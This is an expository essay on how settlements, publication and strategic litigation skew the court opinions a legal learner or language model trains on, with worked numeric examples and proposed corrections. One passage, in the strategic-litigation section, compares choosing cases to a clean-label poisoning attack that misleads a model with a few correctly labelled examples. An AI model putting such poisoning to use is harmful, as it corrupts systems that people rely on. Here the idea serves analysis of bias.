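Henderson and colleagues tested four automatic filters on quotations from the Supreme Court. One was from *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the Court quoted a law against interracial marriage in order to strike it down. Another was from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which held that the descendants of enslaved people were not citizens. All four filters rated the *Loving* quotation as more likely to be toxic than the *Dred Scott* quotation. The scores also depended heavily on the length of the passage. When the researchers added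 two sentences on either side of the sentences one filter had rated most toxic, the scores fell by more than half. A developer who screened short passages could therefore delete *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*, while one who screened longer passages might keep both.

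## What a learner gets right and wrong from selected cases

The filters between an incident and a training corpus can give a learner the wrong mix of cases, or the wrong results for cases of the same kind. A learner can often still find the legal line when only the mix is wrong, but wrong results lead it to put the line in the wrong place.

### A hundred opinions about a hundred thousand falls

Suppose 100,000 people fall on icy pavements outside shops. The shopkeeper clearly acted lawfully in 90,000 of these incidents and clearly acted unlawfully in 4,000. The other 6,000 are borderline, and courts would hold the shopkeeper liable in half of them. Courts publish 80 opinions on the borderline incidents, 10 on the clearly lawful ones and 10 on the clearly unlawful ones.

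| Kind of incident | Incidents | Liable if courts decided them all | Published opinions | Liable in the opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful | 90,000 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Borderline | 6,000 | 3,000 | 80 | 40 |
| Clearly unlawful | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 100,000 | 7,000 (7%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

A borderline incident has a 1 in 75 chance of producing an opinion, compared with 1 in 9,000 for a clearly lawful one. A learner that treated the opinions as a fair sample would conclude that shopkeepers are to blame for half of all falls, when the true figure is 7 percent.

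But the results within each row are right. In both the opinions and the world, shopkeepers lose none of the clearly lawful cases, half of the borderline ones and all of the clearly unlawful ones. This is covariate shift, so a learner can infer the rule correctly from the opinions but not the base rate. If it found out from another source how common each kind of incident is, it could reweight the opinions and recover the 7 percent.

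Priest and Klein drew a similar distinction in 1984. In a passage that Siegelman and Donohue quote, they wrote that appellate cases give the most direct view of legal doctrine but show very little about how rules affect people's behavior.

A wrong base rate can also distort judgments about individual cases, because people seldom describe an incident completely. Suppose a shopkeeper tells a chatbot that someone slipped outside, and mentions one detail that is three times as common in unlawful incidents as in lawful ones. Among all falls, the odds of liability are 7 to 93, and the detail raises them to 21 to 93, a probability of 18 percent. A learner that took its starting odds from the opinions would begin at even odds and end at 75 percent. It would predict that the shopkeeper would probably lose, even though it weighed the detail correctly.

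### Settlements that move the line

Now suppose insurers can tell which borderline cases they would lose, and they settle half of those. Then 20 of the 40 borderline opinions against shopkeepers are never written. The remaining 60 borderline opinions include 20 losses for shopkeepers, so the liability rate falls from 50 to 33 percent. This selection on outcome leads the learner to underestimate how often courts would find borderline conduct liable.

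Meanwhile, the overall liability rate in the opinions falls to 30 in 80, or 37.5 percent, which is closer to the true rate of 7 percent than before. Someone who compared only these overall rates would think the settlements had made the record more accurate.

A formula separates the two kinds of damage. Let p be the chance that a court would find liability on recorded facts x. Let s₁(x) be the chance that a dispute with those facts produces an opinion if the defendant would lose, and s₀(x) the same chance if the defendant would win. Then

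odds of liability in the record = p/(1 − p) × s₁(x)/s₀(x)

If s₁ and s₀ are equal for every x, the last fraction is 1 and only the mix of cases changes. If defendants settle half the cases they would lose, the fraction is one half.

To see how this affects a legal line, suppose the shopkeeper has an even chance of losing when the ice has lain for six hours, and each extra hour doubles the odds of losing. The result is a matter of chance because the opinions leave out things that affected it, such as how convincing the witnesses were.

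| Hours the ice lay | Liable if courts decided every dispute | Liable in the opinions after settlements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 20% |
| 6 | 50% | 33% |
| 7 | 67% | 50% |
| 8 | 80% | 67% |

A learner that looked for the point of even odds would put the line at seven hours instead of six.

The learner would still learn correctly that each extra hour doubles the odds, because the insurers settled the same share of losing cases at every delay. If that share depends on the facts, the learner will also misjudge how much each reason counts. Suppose a customer's warning about the ice really doubles the odds of liability, and insurers settle three quarters of the losing cases with a warning and half of those without one. In the opinions, a warning then multiplies the odds of liability by 2 × (1/4)/(1/2) = 1, so the learner would wrongly conclude that warnings do not matter.

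Fuller opinions reduce this problem. If judges recorded every fact that affected the result, disputes with the same recorded facts would all come out the same way, and settlement could only make some kinds of dispute rarer among decided cases.

### Why close cases may teach best

There is a good argument that the surplus of close cases helps a learner. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner selects which examples a person should label, usually those whose labels are most uncertain. Suppose the line for clearing ice is known only to fall somewhere in the first 24 hours. The learner first requests a label for a delay of 12 hours, then for 6 or 18 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers locate the line to within a minute and a half. If the true line is at six hours, ten delays picked at random would leave a gap around it of about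 four hours on average.

*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) discusses the "teaching dimension", the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to convey a rule to any learner that fits its answers to the examples. The paper also cites a result about a particular learner, the support vector machine, which separates two groups of examples with a straight line, or the equivalent in more dimensions, placed as far as possible from the nearest example on each side. Examples farther away don't affect the line. A teacher who can choose any examples needs only two to teach this learner any such line.

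Judges also describe some of the easy cases that the sample lacks. A judge deciding a close case will often state the settled rule first and mention situations that plainly fall on either side of it. In an opinion about a six-hour delay, the judge might remark that nobody has to shovel during a blizzard and that leaving ice for a week is careless, which gives the reader two easy examples as well as the hard one. Crowe (2018) argues in *Not-So-Easy Cases* that most appellate cases are neither easy nor hard, and that the judges reach a tentative answer by intuition and then have to explain it. If that is right, a typical appellate opinion mostly explains existing law, which is useful to a model that reads the whole text.

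These arguments are convincing for a learner that wants to locate a line and can trust the results. But in active learning the learner picks the questions and someone answers them honestly, whereas litigants pick the cases that reach a judge and may withdraw those with unwelcome answers. A good witness or a timely settlement can also most easily change the results near the line. In the example with settlements, the 20 clear opinions give little information about where the line is but contain no errors, while the 60 borderline ones make the learner too lenient toward shopkeepers.

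Close cases may also fail to show which rule draws the line. As Caputo notes, precedent may support several possible rules equally well. If every close case followed a snowfall that ended at six in the morning, "clear the ice within six hours" and "clear the ice by noon" would fit all of them. One routine case in which the snow stopped in the afternoon could be enough to distinguish the two rules.

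### Judges who generalize from the case at hand

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has argued that selection misleads judges and scholars as well as outsiders. He starts from the idea that a rule is a generalization people follow even where it fits badly. A restaurant's "no dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, on its wording, admits a bear. If people went to court over this rule, they would probably argue about guide dogs and bears. Someone who read the opinions would learn a lot about these unusual cases but might never read about ordinary customers who follow the rule and leave their dogs at home.

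Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses this kind of selection to explain the appeal of legal realism, whose proponents held that judges can find legal support for almost any result. If selection works as Priest and Klein suggested, disputes reach court only when each side has a plausible argument, so litigated cases seem to confirm the realists' claim. It is a mistake to use these cases to judge how much rules constrain people in general, because they are the cases in which rules constrain people least. A model that learned from them would tend to describe settled matters as open to debate.

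This argument is somewhat too broad, because courts also decide many one-sided cases, including most debt suits. It applies much better to reasoned opinions than to judgments in general, but it still matters here because a language model learns mostly from reasoned opinions.

Schauer argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that individual cases distort the rules judges make. A common-law judge settles one dispute and announces a rule for a whole class of future disputes. To choose a good rule, the judge has to picture that class. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. For instance, people overestimate the chance of a hurricane in the next ten years if one struck last week. The case before the judge is the easiest example to think of, and having to decide it draws even more attention to its details.

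Schauer's main example is *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the US Supreme Court made it very hard for public officials to win libel suits. The Court had almost no experience of libel law. The suit before it came from a powerful Alabama official, and verdicts of this kind threatened to cripple the civil rights movement. The Court required officials to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. No other country adopted this rule in the following four decades. Schauer argues that a more ordinary libel suit would almost certainly have produced a different rule, though he does not claim that the Court's rule is wrong.

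In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court had to decide when expert witnesses may testify. The expert in that case blamed a tire's failure on a manufacturing or design defect, although its users had driven it until it was bald and repaired it badly more than once. Schauer thinks that the resulting rule is suited to dealing with bogus experts, and that the Court had no serious data on how common they are.

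The same bias can make a good rule look bad. Suppose a rule gives the right result in 99,000 of 100,000 incidents. If one in 100 wrong results reaches an appeals court, but only one in 10,000 right results does, the judges will see about ten of each. They may conclude that the rule fails half the time, when it fails only 1 percent of the time, and start adding exceptions. Selection can also keep a bad rule in place. Once a court has announced the rule, disputes that clearly fall under it tend to settle, so the court gets few chances to reconsider it.

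Schauer's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He offers his cases as proof that the distortion can happen, and admits that the same bias may have influenced which ones he remembered. He cites studies in which irrelevant starting figures swayed judges' damage awards and sentences, but these are decisions about individuals, not general rules. American views about the press may also have shaped *Sullivan* more than the facts of the suit did. *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply to the article, accepts the risks he describes but suggests that he may judge the common law too harshly overall.

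A learner that turned from judicial opinions to statutes would find some of the same distortion. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out in *The Trouble with Cases* that lawmakers increasingly write rules in response to notorious and unusual events.

If Schauer is even partly right, judges write rules with unusual cases in mind, so those rules correct for a skewed sample less reliably than they seem to. How much this matters depends on the learner's purpose. Someone who wants to know whether an American official will win a libel suit should learn the actual-malice rule, since it is the law, but the rule would mislead someone who wants to know how careful people expect one another to be with the truth.

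Judges occasionally announce a rule so narrow that it has little use beyond the case. A passage published by the University of Virginia School of Law makes this criticism of *Morse v. Frederick*, which concerned a student's "Bong Hits 4 Jesus" banner. The case was only the Supreme Court's fourth on student speech and its first in more than a decade, and it hardly resembled the disputes that lower courts find difficult. The opinion focused on the apparent encouragement of drug use and gave those courts almost no guidance on anything else.

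### When a sympathetic case bends the rule

In Schauer's account, judges are mistaken about what other cases are like. In Shahshahani's formal model, a judge can make a poor rule even when they know what other cases are like.

An example is *Garcia v. Google*. Cindy Lee Garcia had briefly appeared in what she thought was an action film. It turned out to be an attack on the prophet Muhammad, with insults dubbed over her lines, and she received death threats. She claimed copyright in her performance to make YouTube remove the trailer. Such a claim would normally fail, because film-making would become unworkable if every minor performer held a copyright. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for her anyway in 2014, but a larger panel reversed that decision in 2015.

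The model gives each case two features, both measured from 0 to 1. For the icy pavement, let x₁ be how careful the shopkeeper was, and let x₂ be how badly the fall has affected the walker's life. Ideally, in this model, the walker should win whenever x₂ is greater than x₁. But the law can take account only of care, so the court must choose a minimum level of care, r, and shopkeepers who fall below it lose. If cases are spread evenly, the best available minimum is one half. The court's satisfaction with its decision is

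U = −|r − ½| + e × (1 if this case comes out right, 0 if not)

where e is how much the court cares about the parties in front of it.

Suppose e is 0.25, the shopkeeper's care was 0.6 and the walker's hardship is 0.8. The shopkeeper wins under the best general rule, although ideally the walker should. The court can let her win by raising the minimum to 0.6. This makes the rule worse by 0.1, but the court gains 0.25 from her winning, so it raises the minimum, and every shopkeeper must now meet the higher standard. If the care had been 0.9 and the hardship 0.95, the court would have had to raise the minimum by 0.4, which is more than the 0.25 it would gain, so it would have let her lose.

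Close cases are therefore more likely to produce a bad rule, both because bending the rule does less harm and because a conflict is more likely. The walker's hardship exceeds the shopkeeper's care in 40 percent of cases when the care is 0.6, and in 10 percent when it is 0.9. But the bad rules that close cases produce are only slightly bad. In the single-court version of the model, cases with no special hardship never produce a bad rule. This is the main disagreement with Schauer, who thinks ordinary cases distort rules too.

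Shahshahani then adds a lawyer who cares only about the rule and may turn down one case. If she does, a random case decides the law instead. This lawyer improves the law on average, even if she wants an extreme rule. Suppose e varies evenly between 0 and one half. A random case then moves the rule about one time in six, and the average movement across all cases is 1/48, or about 0.021. A lawyer who wanted the strictest possible standard would turn down the one case in twelve that would loosen it. The average movement would fall to about 0.012, because she would remove half of the harmful cases and their random replacements would usually do no harm.

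But nearly all the remaining movement would be toward stricter rules, whereas the errors from random cases cancel out on average. A learner that compared many fields of law might do worse with the one-sided errors, even though they are smaller. The benefit also depends on the lawyer having little power. If she has extreme views and can keep waiting for the perfect case, the law ends up worse than if she were never involved.

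The model assumes that later judges cannot change the rule. The reversal in Garcia's case shows that this assumption is too strong, but the model still gives a reason to worry about any filter that favors sympathetic plaintiffs. Shahshahani (2025), in *When Hard Cases Make Bad Law*, argues that strict limits on who may sue can act as such a filter by steering lawmaking toward hard cases.

### Correct rulings that teach the wrong rule

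Strategic litigation means bringing a case mainly to change the law. The lawyers in *Brown v. Board of Education* challenged segregated schools, but they designed the case to undermine the doctrine of "separate but equal" everywhere. Dutz and colleagues model this as a machine learning problem in which a high court decides cases by a fixed rule. Lower courts cannot see that rule, so they learn one from the high court's past decisions. A litigant who knows how both will behave chooses which cases the high court hears to change what the lower courts learn.

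In the simplest version, each case is a point on a line, and a lower court copies the result of the nearest precedent. Suppose the high court holds shopkeepers liable for delays of six hours or more. So far it has excused a delay of two hours and condemned one of ten, so the lower courts switch results at the midpoint, which is also six hours. An insurers' association now brings a case with a delay of just under six hours, and the shopkeeper correctly wins. The midpoint between the nearest opposing precedents moves to almost eight hours, so the lower courts now excuse seven-hour delays that the high court would condemn.

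Although every ruling in this story is correct and the association chose its case by the facts, the lower courts learned the wrong rule because no precedent covered delays between six and ten hours. Under covariate shift, a learner gets the right rule only if the selected cases leave no large gap near the line, or if the learner happens to fill the gap correctly. A ruling in a walker's seven-hour case could correct most of the error, but a repeat-player insurer might pay her to settle.

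A similar trick in machine learning is the clean-label poisoning attack, in which an attacker adds correctly labeled examples to a training set to make the model err on a chosen target. The litigant modeled here aims more broadly to change the rule for all future cases.

Dutz and colleagues show that a litigant who chooses which cases to bring may gain by losing. Suppose the litigant wants plaintiffs to win in only 10 percent of possible cases, while the high court would decide every case the opposite way. There are no precedents yet, and the lower courts rule for plaintiffs by default, so they disagree with the litigant in 90 percent of cases. The litigant brings one of the cases it wants plaintiffs to win, and loses. The lower courts then follow their only precedent and rule against every plaintiff, which cuts the disagreement to 10 percent.

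Choosing one case at a time can also backfire. Suppose a walkers' association wants a five-hour line, the high court's own line is six hours, and there are no precedents. If the association first brings a case with a delay of 4.9 hours, the shopkeeper wins. The shortest delay for which a walker can win is six hours, so the lower courts' line can never fall below 5.45. If the association had instead brought cases at four and six hours, the line would have been exactly five. In other situations, any case brought alone makes things worse for the litigant, but several together achieve the goal.

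When cases involve several facts, Dutz and colleagues assume that the lower courts learn like a support vector machine. The litigant can then often impose its preferred boundary with just two cases. This works if the preferred boundary crosses the high court's at an angle of less than 90 degrees and no precedent lies exactly on the preferred boundary or in the region where the two boundaries disagree. The litigant brings one case that plaintiffs win and one that they lose, very close together on opposite sides of the preferred boundary. These become the nearest opposing precedents, and the lower courts ignore all other precedents. If cases are spread evenly in all directions around the crossing point, a boundary tilted 60 degrees from the high court's makes the lower courts disagree with the high court in a third of all cases.

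Two examples are therefore enough for a teacher to convey a rule to this learner, or for a litigant to mislead it. The best protection is a precedent in the disputed region, because the lower courts must respect it. Routine decisions could provide that protection, but appeals courts leave most of them unpublished, so most are not binding precedent.

The litigant in the model has unrealistic advantages. It knows how the high court will rule, and no opponent chooses cases. For the two-case result, it can also invent any facts. Elsewhere, Dutz and colleagues mostly make it choose from a fixed set of disputes, since nobody can litigate a hypothetical case. With d relevant facts, it can then achieve anything the set allows by using at most d + 1 of the disputes. They accept that we may learn nothing from such a simple model about real American courts, where judges also give reasons. The model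 describes some machine learners more closely. A program that looks up the most similar precedent and copies its result is much like the one-dimensional lower court, and it would make the same mistake about a seven-hour delay.

### Testing a trained model for selection

Experiments on legal prediction models show that a learner can pick up the wrong lesson and still pass its tests. *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined Legal-BERT, an older language model with further training on legal text. Many of its predictions relied on less than 5 percent of the words in the description of the facts, and the most influential words were mainly punctuation marks and function words such as "the". In one example, changing some characters reversed the prediction, even though the meaning stayed essentially the same.

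Chen and colleagues blame this partly on an unbalanced sample. In their hypothetical set of robbery cases, the men happened to cause more serious damage than the women. The judges gave longer sentences for the damage, but a model could learn to predict longer sentences for men. Removing irrelevant words from the training text, or steering the model's attention away from them, improved performance on three legal datasets.

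Their explanation of why ordinary tests miss such errors also applies to the filters of litigation. Researchers usually test a model on cases from the same source as its training data, so the test cases have passed through the same filters. In the example of the 100,000 falls, a model that expected shopkeepers to be liable half the time would look perfectly calibrated on new published opinions. Its error would show up only when people asked about ordinary falls.

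These experiments do not isolate the effect of how litigation selects cases, and neither do the earlier ones on giveaway phrases in tribunal judgments or irrelevant details in Chinese cases. A direct test could use invented disputes, as Kastellec and Lax did for police searches. Researchers would write a large set of incidents with known results and train one model on a random sample. They would train a second on an equally large sample with too many close cases, and a third on a sample that also left out half the cases defendants would lose, as if they had settled them. All three models would answer the same questions about routine conduct. If the second model overstated how often shopkeepers are liable, the cause would be the excess of close cases. If the third also excused longer delays than the second, the cause would be the missing settled cases.

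## Ways to correct for the selection

### Counting some opinions more than others

When a sample has the wrong mix of cases, statisticians often correct it by inverse-probability weighting. They count each case in the sample as 1/p cases, where p is the chance that a case of that kind enters the sample. In the invented example of the 100,000 falls, one in 9,000 clearly lawful incidents led to a published opinion, so each of those opinions counts as 9,000 incidents.

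| Kind of incident | Published opinions | Weight | Incidents represented | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful | 10 | 9,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Borderline | 80 | 75 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Clearly unlawful | 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The weighted opinions give 7,000 liable shopkeepers in 100,000 falls, which is the true 7 percent. A developer could get a similar effect in training by repeating the opinions that have large weights.

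The weights have to come from data outside the opinions. For federal appeals, the publication rates that Brown and colleagues found imply that an opinion in a prisoner's civil rights appeal should count about 29 times, and one in an environmental appeal about 1.7 times. These weights would restore the mix of appeals but not the mix of disputes, because nobody counts the falls that lead to no complaint. Large weights also magnify chance variation in the number of published opinions. If courts had happened to publish 13 opinions on clearly lawful falls instead of 10, the same weight would produce an estimate of 117,000 incidents instead of 90,000.

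Weighting cannot correct for a kind of case that never produces an opinion. If nobody ever sues a shopkeeper who salted the pavement, p is zero and there are no opinions about such shopkeepers to weight.

Ordinary weights also do not correct for selection on outcome. When insurers settle half of the borderline cases they would lose, 60 borderline opinions remain, 20 of them losses. A weight of 100 scales these up to the original 6,000 incidents, but with 2,000 liable shopkeepers instead of 3,000. The right weights would be 150 for a loss and 75 for a win, but finding them requires knowing how the settled cases would have ended.

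### Estimating what the databases missed

Cheng (2018), in *Selected Legal Applications for Bayesian Methods*, proposes a way to estimate how much the outcome of a ruling affects its chance of appearing in a database. The method comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, a researcher catches ten, tags them and puts them back. If two of the ten fish she catches the next day have tags, the pond probably holds about 50.

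Two legal databases can serve as the two catches in a capture-recapture estimate. Suppose each holds 90 rulings that exclude a certain kind of expert witness, and 81 of these are in both. That heavy overlap implies about 100 exclusions in all (90 × 90 / 81), of which the databases together hold 99. Suppose each also holds 40 rulings that admit such a witness, but only 20 of these are in both. The lighter overlap implies about 80 admissions in all (40 × 40 / 20), of which the databases together hold 60. Admissions are therefore about 44 percent of all the rulings but only 38 percent of those a lawyer would find in the databases.

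Cheng considered expert testimony on why innocent suspects confess. A judge who excludes this testimony has probably badly weakened the defense and may feel obliged to give reasons, while a judge who admits it has little to explain. Convicted defendants can also appeal exclusions, so more of these rulings appear in appellate opinions. Lawyers and judges who survey the available rulings would then think exclusion is more common than it is, and courts have relied on such surveys.

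Cheng's full model accounts for the fact that some cases attract more attention than others and some databases collect more cases than others. In simulations with six databases and 250 cases, judges admitted the evidence in 33 percent of the cases. Under strong publication bias, the admission rate in the databases was 14 percent, and the model corrected it to 35 percent. Under moderate bias, the rate in the databases was 24 percent, and the model corrected it to 31 percent.

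The method's main assumption is that databases collect cases independently of one another, except that they all favor officially published opinions. These simulations met that assumption, but real databases may not. McAlister's missing appeals decisions, for example, were in none of the three major commercial databases. Databases that miss the same cases overlap heavily, so the method would estimate that little was missing. Judges also make most evidence rulings aloud, and those can't appear in any collection of opinions.

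### Modeling the choice itself

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, developed the best-known correction for selection on outcome while studying women's work. Economists can see wages only for people who have jobs, and those people may differ in ways that also affect pay. Heckman's correction uses two equations, here adapted to damages in court opinions:

the judge writes an opinion if a + bw + u > 0

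damages = c + dx + e

Here w and x are recorded facts, and u and e stand for everything unrecorded. If unrecorded facts that make an opinion more likely also raise the damages, then u and e are correlated and the opinions overstate typical damages. If u and e both follow bell curves, the overstatement equals a constant k times λ, a number that depends only on the chance of an opinion. λ is about 0.80 for a court that writes opinions in half of its cases and about 1.75 for a court that writes them in a tenth.

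Suppose damages average $58,000 in the first court's opinions and $67,500 in the second's. If the courts hear the same kinds of dispute and treat them alike, the $9,500 gap must come from selection. Dividing it by the difference in λ, 0.95, gives a k of $10,000. The first court's λ is 0.80, so subtracting 0.80 × $10,000 from $58,000 leaves $50,000 as the average for all cases, with or without an opinion.

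The calculation depends on an "exclusion restriction", a fact that affects whether an opinion appears but not the damages. Here that fact is the court's habits in writing opinions, which Hoffman and his co-authors found vary a great deal. But if one court hears bigger disputes, the method will wrongly count the resulting difference in damages as an effect of selection.

Good exclusion restrictions are rare. In *Is the Magic Still There?*, Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used Heckman's method and found only four cases of a potentially valid restriction. The method can be used without one, but the results then depend on the assumed bell curves and can be very imprecise. Most of the articles also misapplied the method. It suits quantities such as damages or months in prison, so predicting a yes-or-no outcome such as liability requires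 a different model.

Kastellec and Lax think modeling the Supreme Court's choice of cases may be the most promising remedy for research on that court, though they note the doubts about Heckman's method. They also mention that researchers can avoid the problem by studying something other than cases. For example, to find out whether Congress constrains the Court, Anna Harvey and Barry Friedman examined all the statutes the justices might have struck down, including those that never came before them.

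### Lenient and strict gatekeepers

Machine learning researchers call a similar problem "selective labels". A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime on bail only if a judge releases him. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on released defendants therefore estimates the risk among people a judge already thought safe enough to release, rather than among all defendants.

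*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses differences between judges to learn how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 similar defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 200 commit another crime. The strict judge releases 400, of whom 60 do. The lenient judge's 400 additional releases therefore led to 140 more defendants committing another crime, a rate of 35 percent.

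That figure holds for all the defendants only if those the judges disagree about are, on average, as risky as the whole group. Chen, Li and Mao consider the general form of this assumption too strong for most uses, so they also work out what can be concluded without it. The lenient judge detained 200 people. The rate for the whole group is 20 percent if none of them would have offended and 40 percent if all of them would have, so the true rate must lie in that range. Chen, Li and Mao train classifiers that allow for the worst case within it.

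The method works poorly for judges who write opinions. A bail judge determines whether the outcome can be observed, but the outcome itself depends on the defendant's later conduct. A trial judge decides both who wins and whether to explain why, so two judges' published results may differ because they disagree about the law. The method would suit insurance adjusters better. If an insurer assigned claims at random and some adjusters settled more readily than others, the additional claims that went to court under the less willing adjusters would show how some of the settled claims might have ended. The method still couldn't show how claims that every adjuster settles would have ended.

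Random assignment also helps detect selection. If a court assigns cases to panels at random, Democratic and Republican appointees should hear similar cases. In *The Problem of Data Bias*, Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2020) analyzed more than 150,000 published federal appeals opinions from 1970 to 2010 and found that case characteristics varied with the judges' party. The panels probably influenced which cases became published opinions, so a comparison of their published results would partly reflect that influence.

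Many studies of this type also assume that a judge who is more lenient overall is at least as lenient in every case. *Judicial Errors*, a paper on Canadian refugee appeals, tested this assumption and rejected it. Decision-makers disagreed in at least 17 percent of appeals, whereas the existing method implied about 7 percent.

### Ranges and spot checks

A researcher who trusts none of these assumptions can still calculate the best and worst cases. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, pointed out that an outcome with a known minimum and maximum limits how far the missing cases can move an average. For liability, the limits are

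lowest possible rate = P(liable | decided) × P(decided)

highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + P(not decided)

Suppose courts decide 33 of 100 similar lawsuits, plaintiffs win 15 of those, and the other 67 settle. If courts had decided all 100, plaintiffs would have won between 15 and 82 percent. The range narrows if we assume that defendants are more willing to settle cases they would lose. Plaintiffs would then have won at least as large a share of the settled cases as of the decided ones, so the lower limit rises to 45 percent. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, which Manski (2003) calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*.

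The range of possible liability rates is as wide as the share of missing cases, so it is nearly useless for everyday conduct. If 6,000 borderline falls lead to 60 opinions, and the shopkeeper loses in 20 of them, the liability rate across all the falls could be anything from 0.3 to 99.3 percent.

Looking at some of the missing cases helps much more. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) describes a dataset of French decisions that apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. An AI model had chosen the examples, so the researchers gave three legal experts 100 decisions the model had rejected, and the experts found no genuine examples among them. If 3 percent of all the rejected decisions had been genuine, a sample of 100 would have had only about a 5 percent chance of containing none, so the true figure is probably below 3 percent. That could still be a lot of cases if the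 model rejected a large number of decisions.

The same check would work for unpublished rulings or for dockets with no opinion. Kastellec and Lax note that a random sample of the cases a court turned down is enough for many research designs. Sampling seems the most useful of these remedies for the effort involved, because researchers can study a few hundred randomly chosen cases instead of making an assumption about all of them. It works only where there is a list of the missing cases to sample from, and such lists exist for lawsuits but not for accidents such as falls.

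### Wider court records

Courts and insurers already hold much of the missing material.

| Source | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dockets | How many suits of each kind people file and how they end | Reasons, settlement terms, disputes that never became suits |
| Trial filings | Each side's account of the facts before anyone knew the result | Neutral findings, and evidence neither side wanted to file |
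| Unpublished opinions | Routine applications of settled rules | Facts and reasons, which are often very brief |
| Settlement records and claim files | What cases were worth, including those no judge decided | Usually who was in the right |

Federal dockets are the easiest of these to get, but *Free PACER* (2023) explains why few scholars use them in bulk. PACER charges ten cents a page, up to three dollars for most documents, and one team paid more than $100,000 for the docket reports of every case filed in 2016. Each court decides for itself whether to waive the fees for researchers, and one scholar failed to get waivers from more than 35 of the 94 district courts. A free federal database of case statistics exists, but it doesn't reliably show even how many motions to dismiss judges decided. The volunteer archive RECAP is also free, but there is no general way to measure how representative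 it is.

Lera and colleagues got around these barriers by using commercial providers, and their sample shows that federal and state filings can be combined on a large scale. But they warn that the courts' codes for how a case ended are often wrong. A model trained on those codes would learn the clerks' errors.

Researchers can also use only periods when courts released more of their judgments. Hu and colleagues repeated part of their analysis of Chinese cases excluding cases filed before January 1, 2014, when a rule requiring courts to post most judgments took effect. This reduces the bias from selective release but not the bias from settlements.

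### Sources on ordinary conduct

Even a complete court record would leave out the shopkeeper who salts the pavement every morning and is never sued. Some legal texts deal with ordinary situations more directly than court opinions do. Model jury instructions define negligence in plain words, typically as a failure to use the care that a reasonably careful person would use. They apply to routine trials as well as unusual ones, but jurors still have to decide what a reasonably careful person would do about ice. The American Law Institute's Restatements organize the common law into general rules with short invented examples, many of them easy cases. But their drafters work largely from appellate opinions, so the Restatements may have some of the same distortion.

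Agency guidance can be much more concrete. A city's instructions on clearing snow may set a deadline in hours, and they address every owner, including those nobody will sue. But an agency may recommend more than the law requires, or more than most people do. Standard contracts show what businesses plan for in transactions that mostly go well. But a company's lawyers usually write them to protect the company, and customers often sign without reading, so the terms are poor evidence of what both sides think is fair.

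Researchers can survey people about what they do and what they expect of others. Surveys can cover conduct that leaves no document, though people may describe themselves as more careful than they are, and a separate survey for every norm would be expensive.

Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, suggest that generative AI could fill part of this gap. Courts already rely on ideas such as "reasonable care" and "ordinary meaning", which depend partly on what most people do or understand, but they often have no good way to measure this. A model trained on a large share of public writing has learned many common patterns, so a court could, for instance, have it complete a sentence many times and see which answer comes up most often. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren would treat the result as evidence to examine, not as the answer, and they warn that careless use could entrench old prejudices.

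Patterns in text match real life only imperfectly. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren cite research on an older technique that represents words as lists of numbers, in which the association of occupations with men or women had a correlation of 0.50 with actual employment. The relationship is real but accounts for only a quarter of the variation. People also write more often about a fall than about the salt that prevents one. And if a model learned about shopkeepers partly from court opinions, using what it learned to correct those opinions is partly circular.

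Common practice can also differ from what the law requires. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most of the industry did without them.

### Telling the model how a text was selected

Developers could also leave the sample unchanged and label each text with the court, the stage of the lawsuit, the standard of review and whether the opinion is precedent. A model might then learn that shopkeepers often lose in published appeals without generalizing that pattern to all disputes.

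Court opinions can be labeled by the stage of the case on a large scale. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a collection drawn from about 1.16 million opinions of American trial courts. In the first version, 17 to 22 percent of the opinions in each part came after the main decision, for example in disputes over lawyers' fees, and the descriptions of the facts often revealed the result. The researchers rebuilt the collection with flags for the procedural stage and removed these opinions. They also found that plaintiffs' win rate had fallen from 22 to 10 percent since the 1980s in at least part of the data, so labels should also include the date.

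Experiments on general web text give some idea of how models use labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90 percent of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label. With full web addresses, a model needed 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to match the average score that a model trained without labels reached with 100 billion. Labels for quality, topic or format made no noticeable difference to training speed. A label such as "published appeal" is closer to those broad categories than to a web address, so it may not help much either. But these experiments measured general performance, not whether a model learned to discount a skewed sample.

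*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a more worrying result from artificial languages, where labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. One plausible reason is that a long prompt contains enough clues for the model to work out the missing label. A shopkeeper who types two sentences about a fall gives the model few clues, which is when it depends most on its base rates.

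Developers could also change what a model learns from each opinion, rather than count each ruling as a win or loss. In a training exercise, they could tell the model that courts excused a delay of three hours and condemned one of nine, then ask about delays of two, six and twelve hours. The right answers would be "lawful", "uncertain" and "unlawful". Exercises based on appeals would also have to account for the standard of review.

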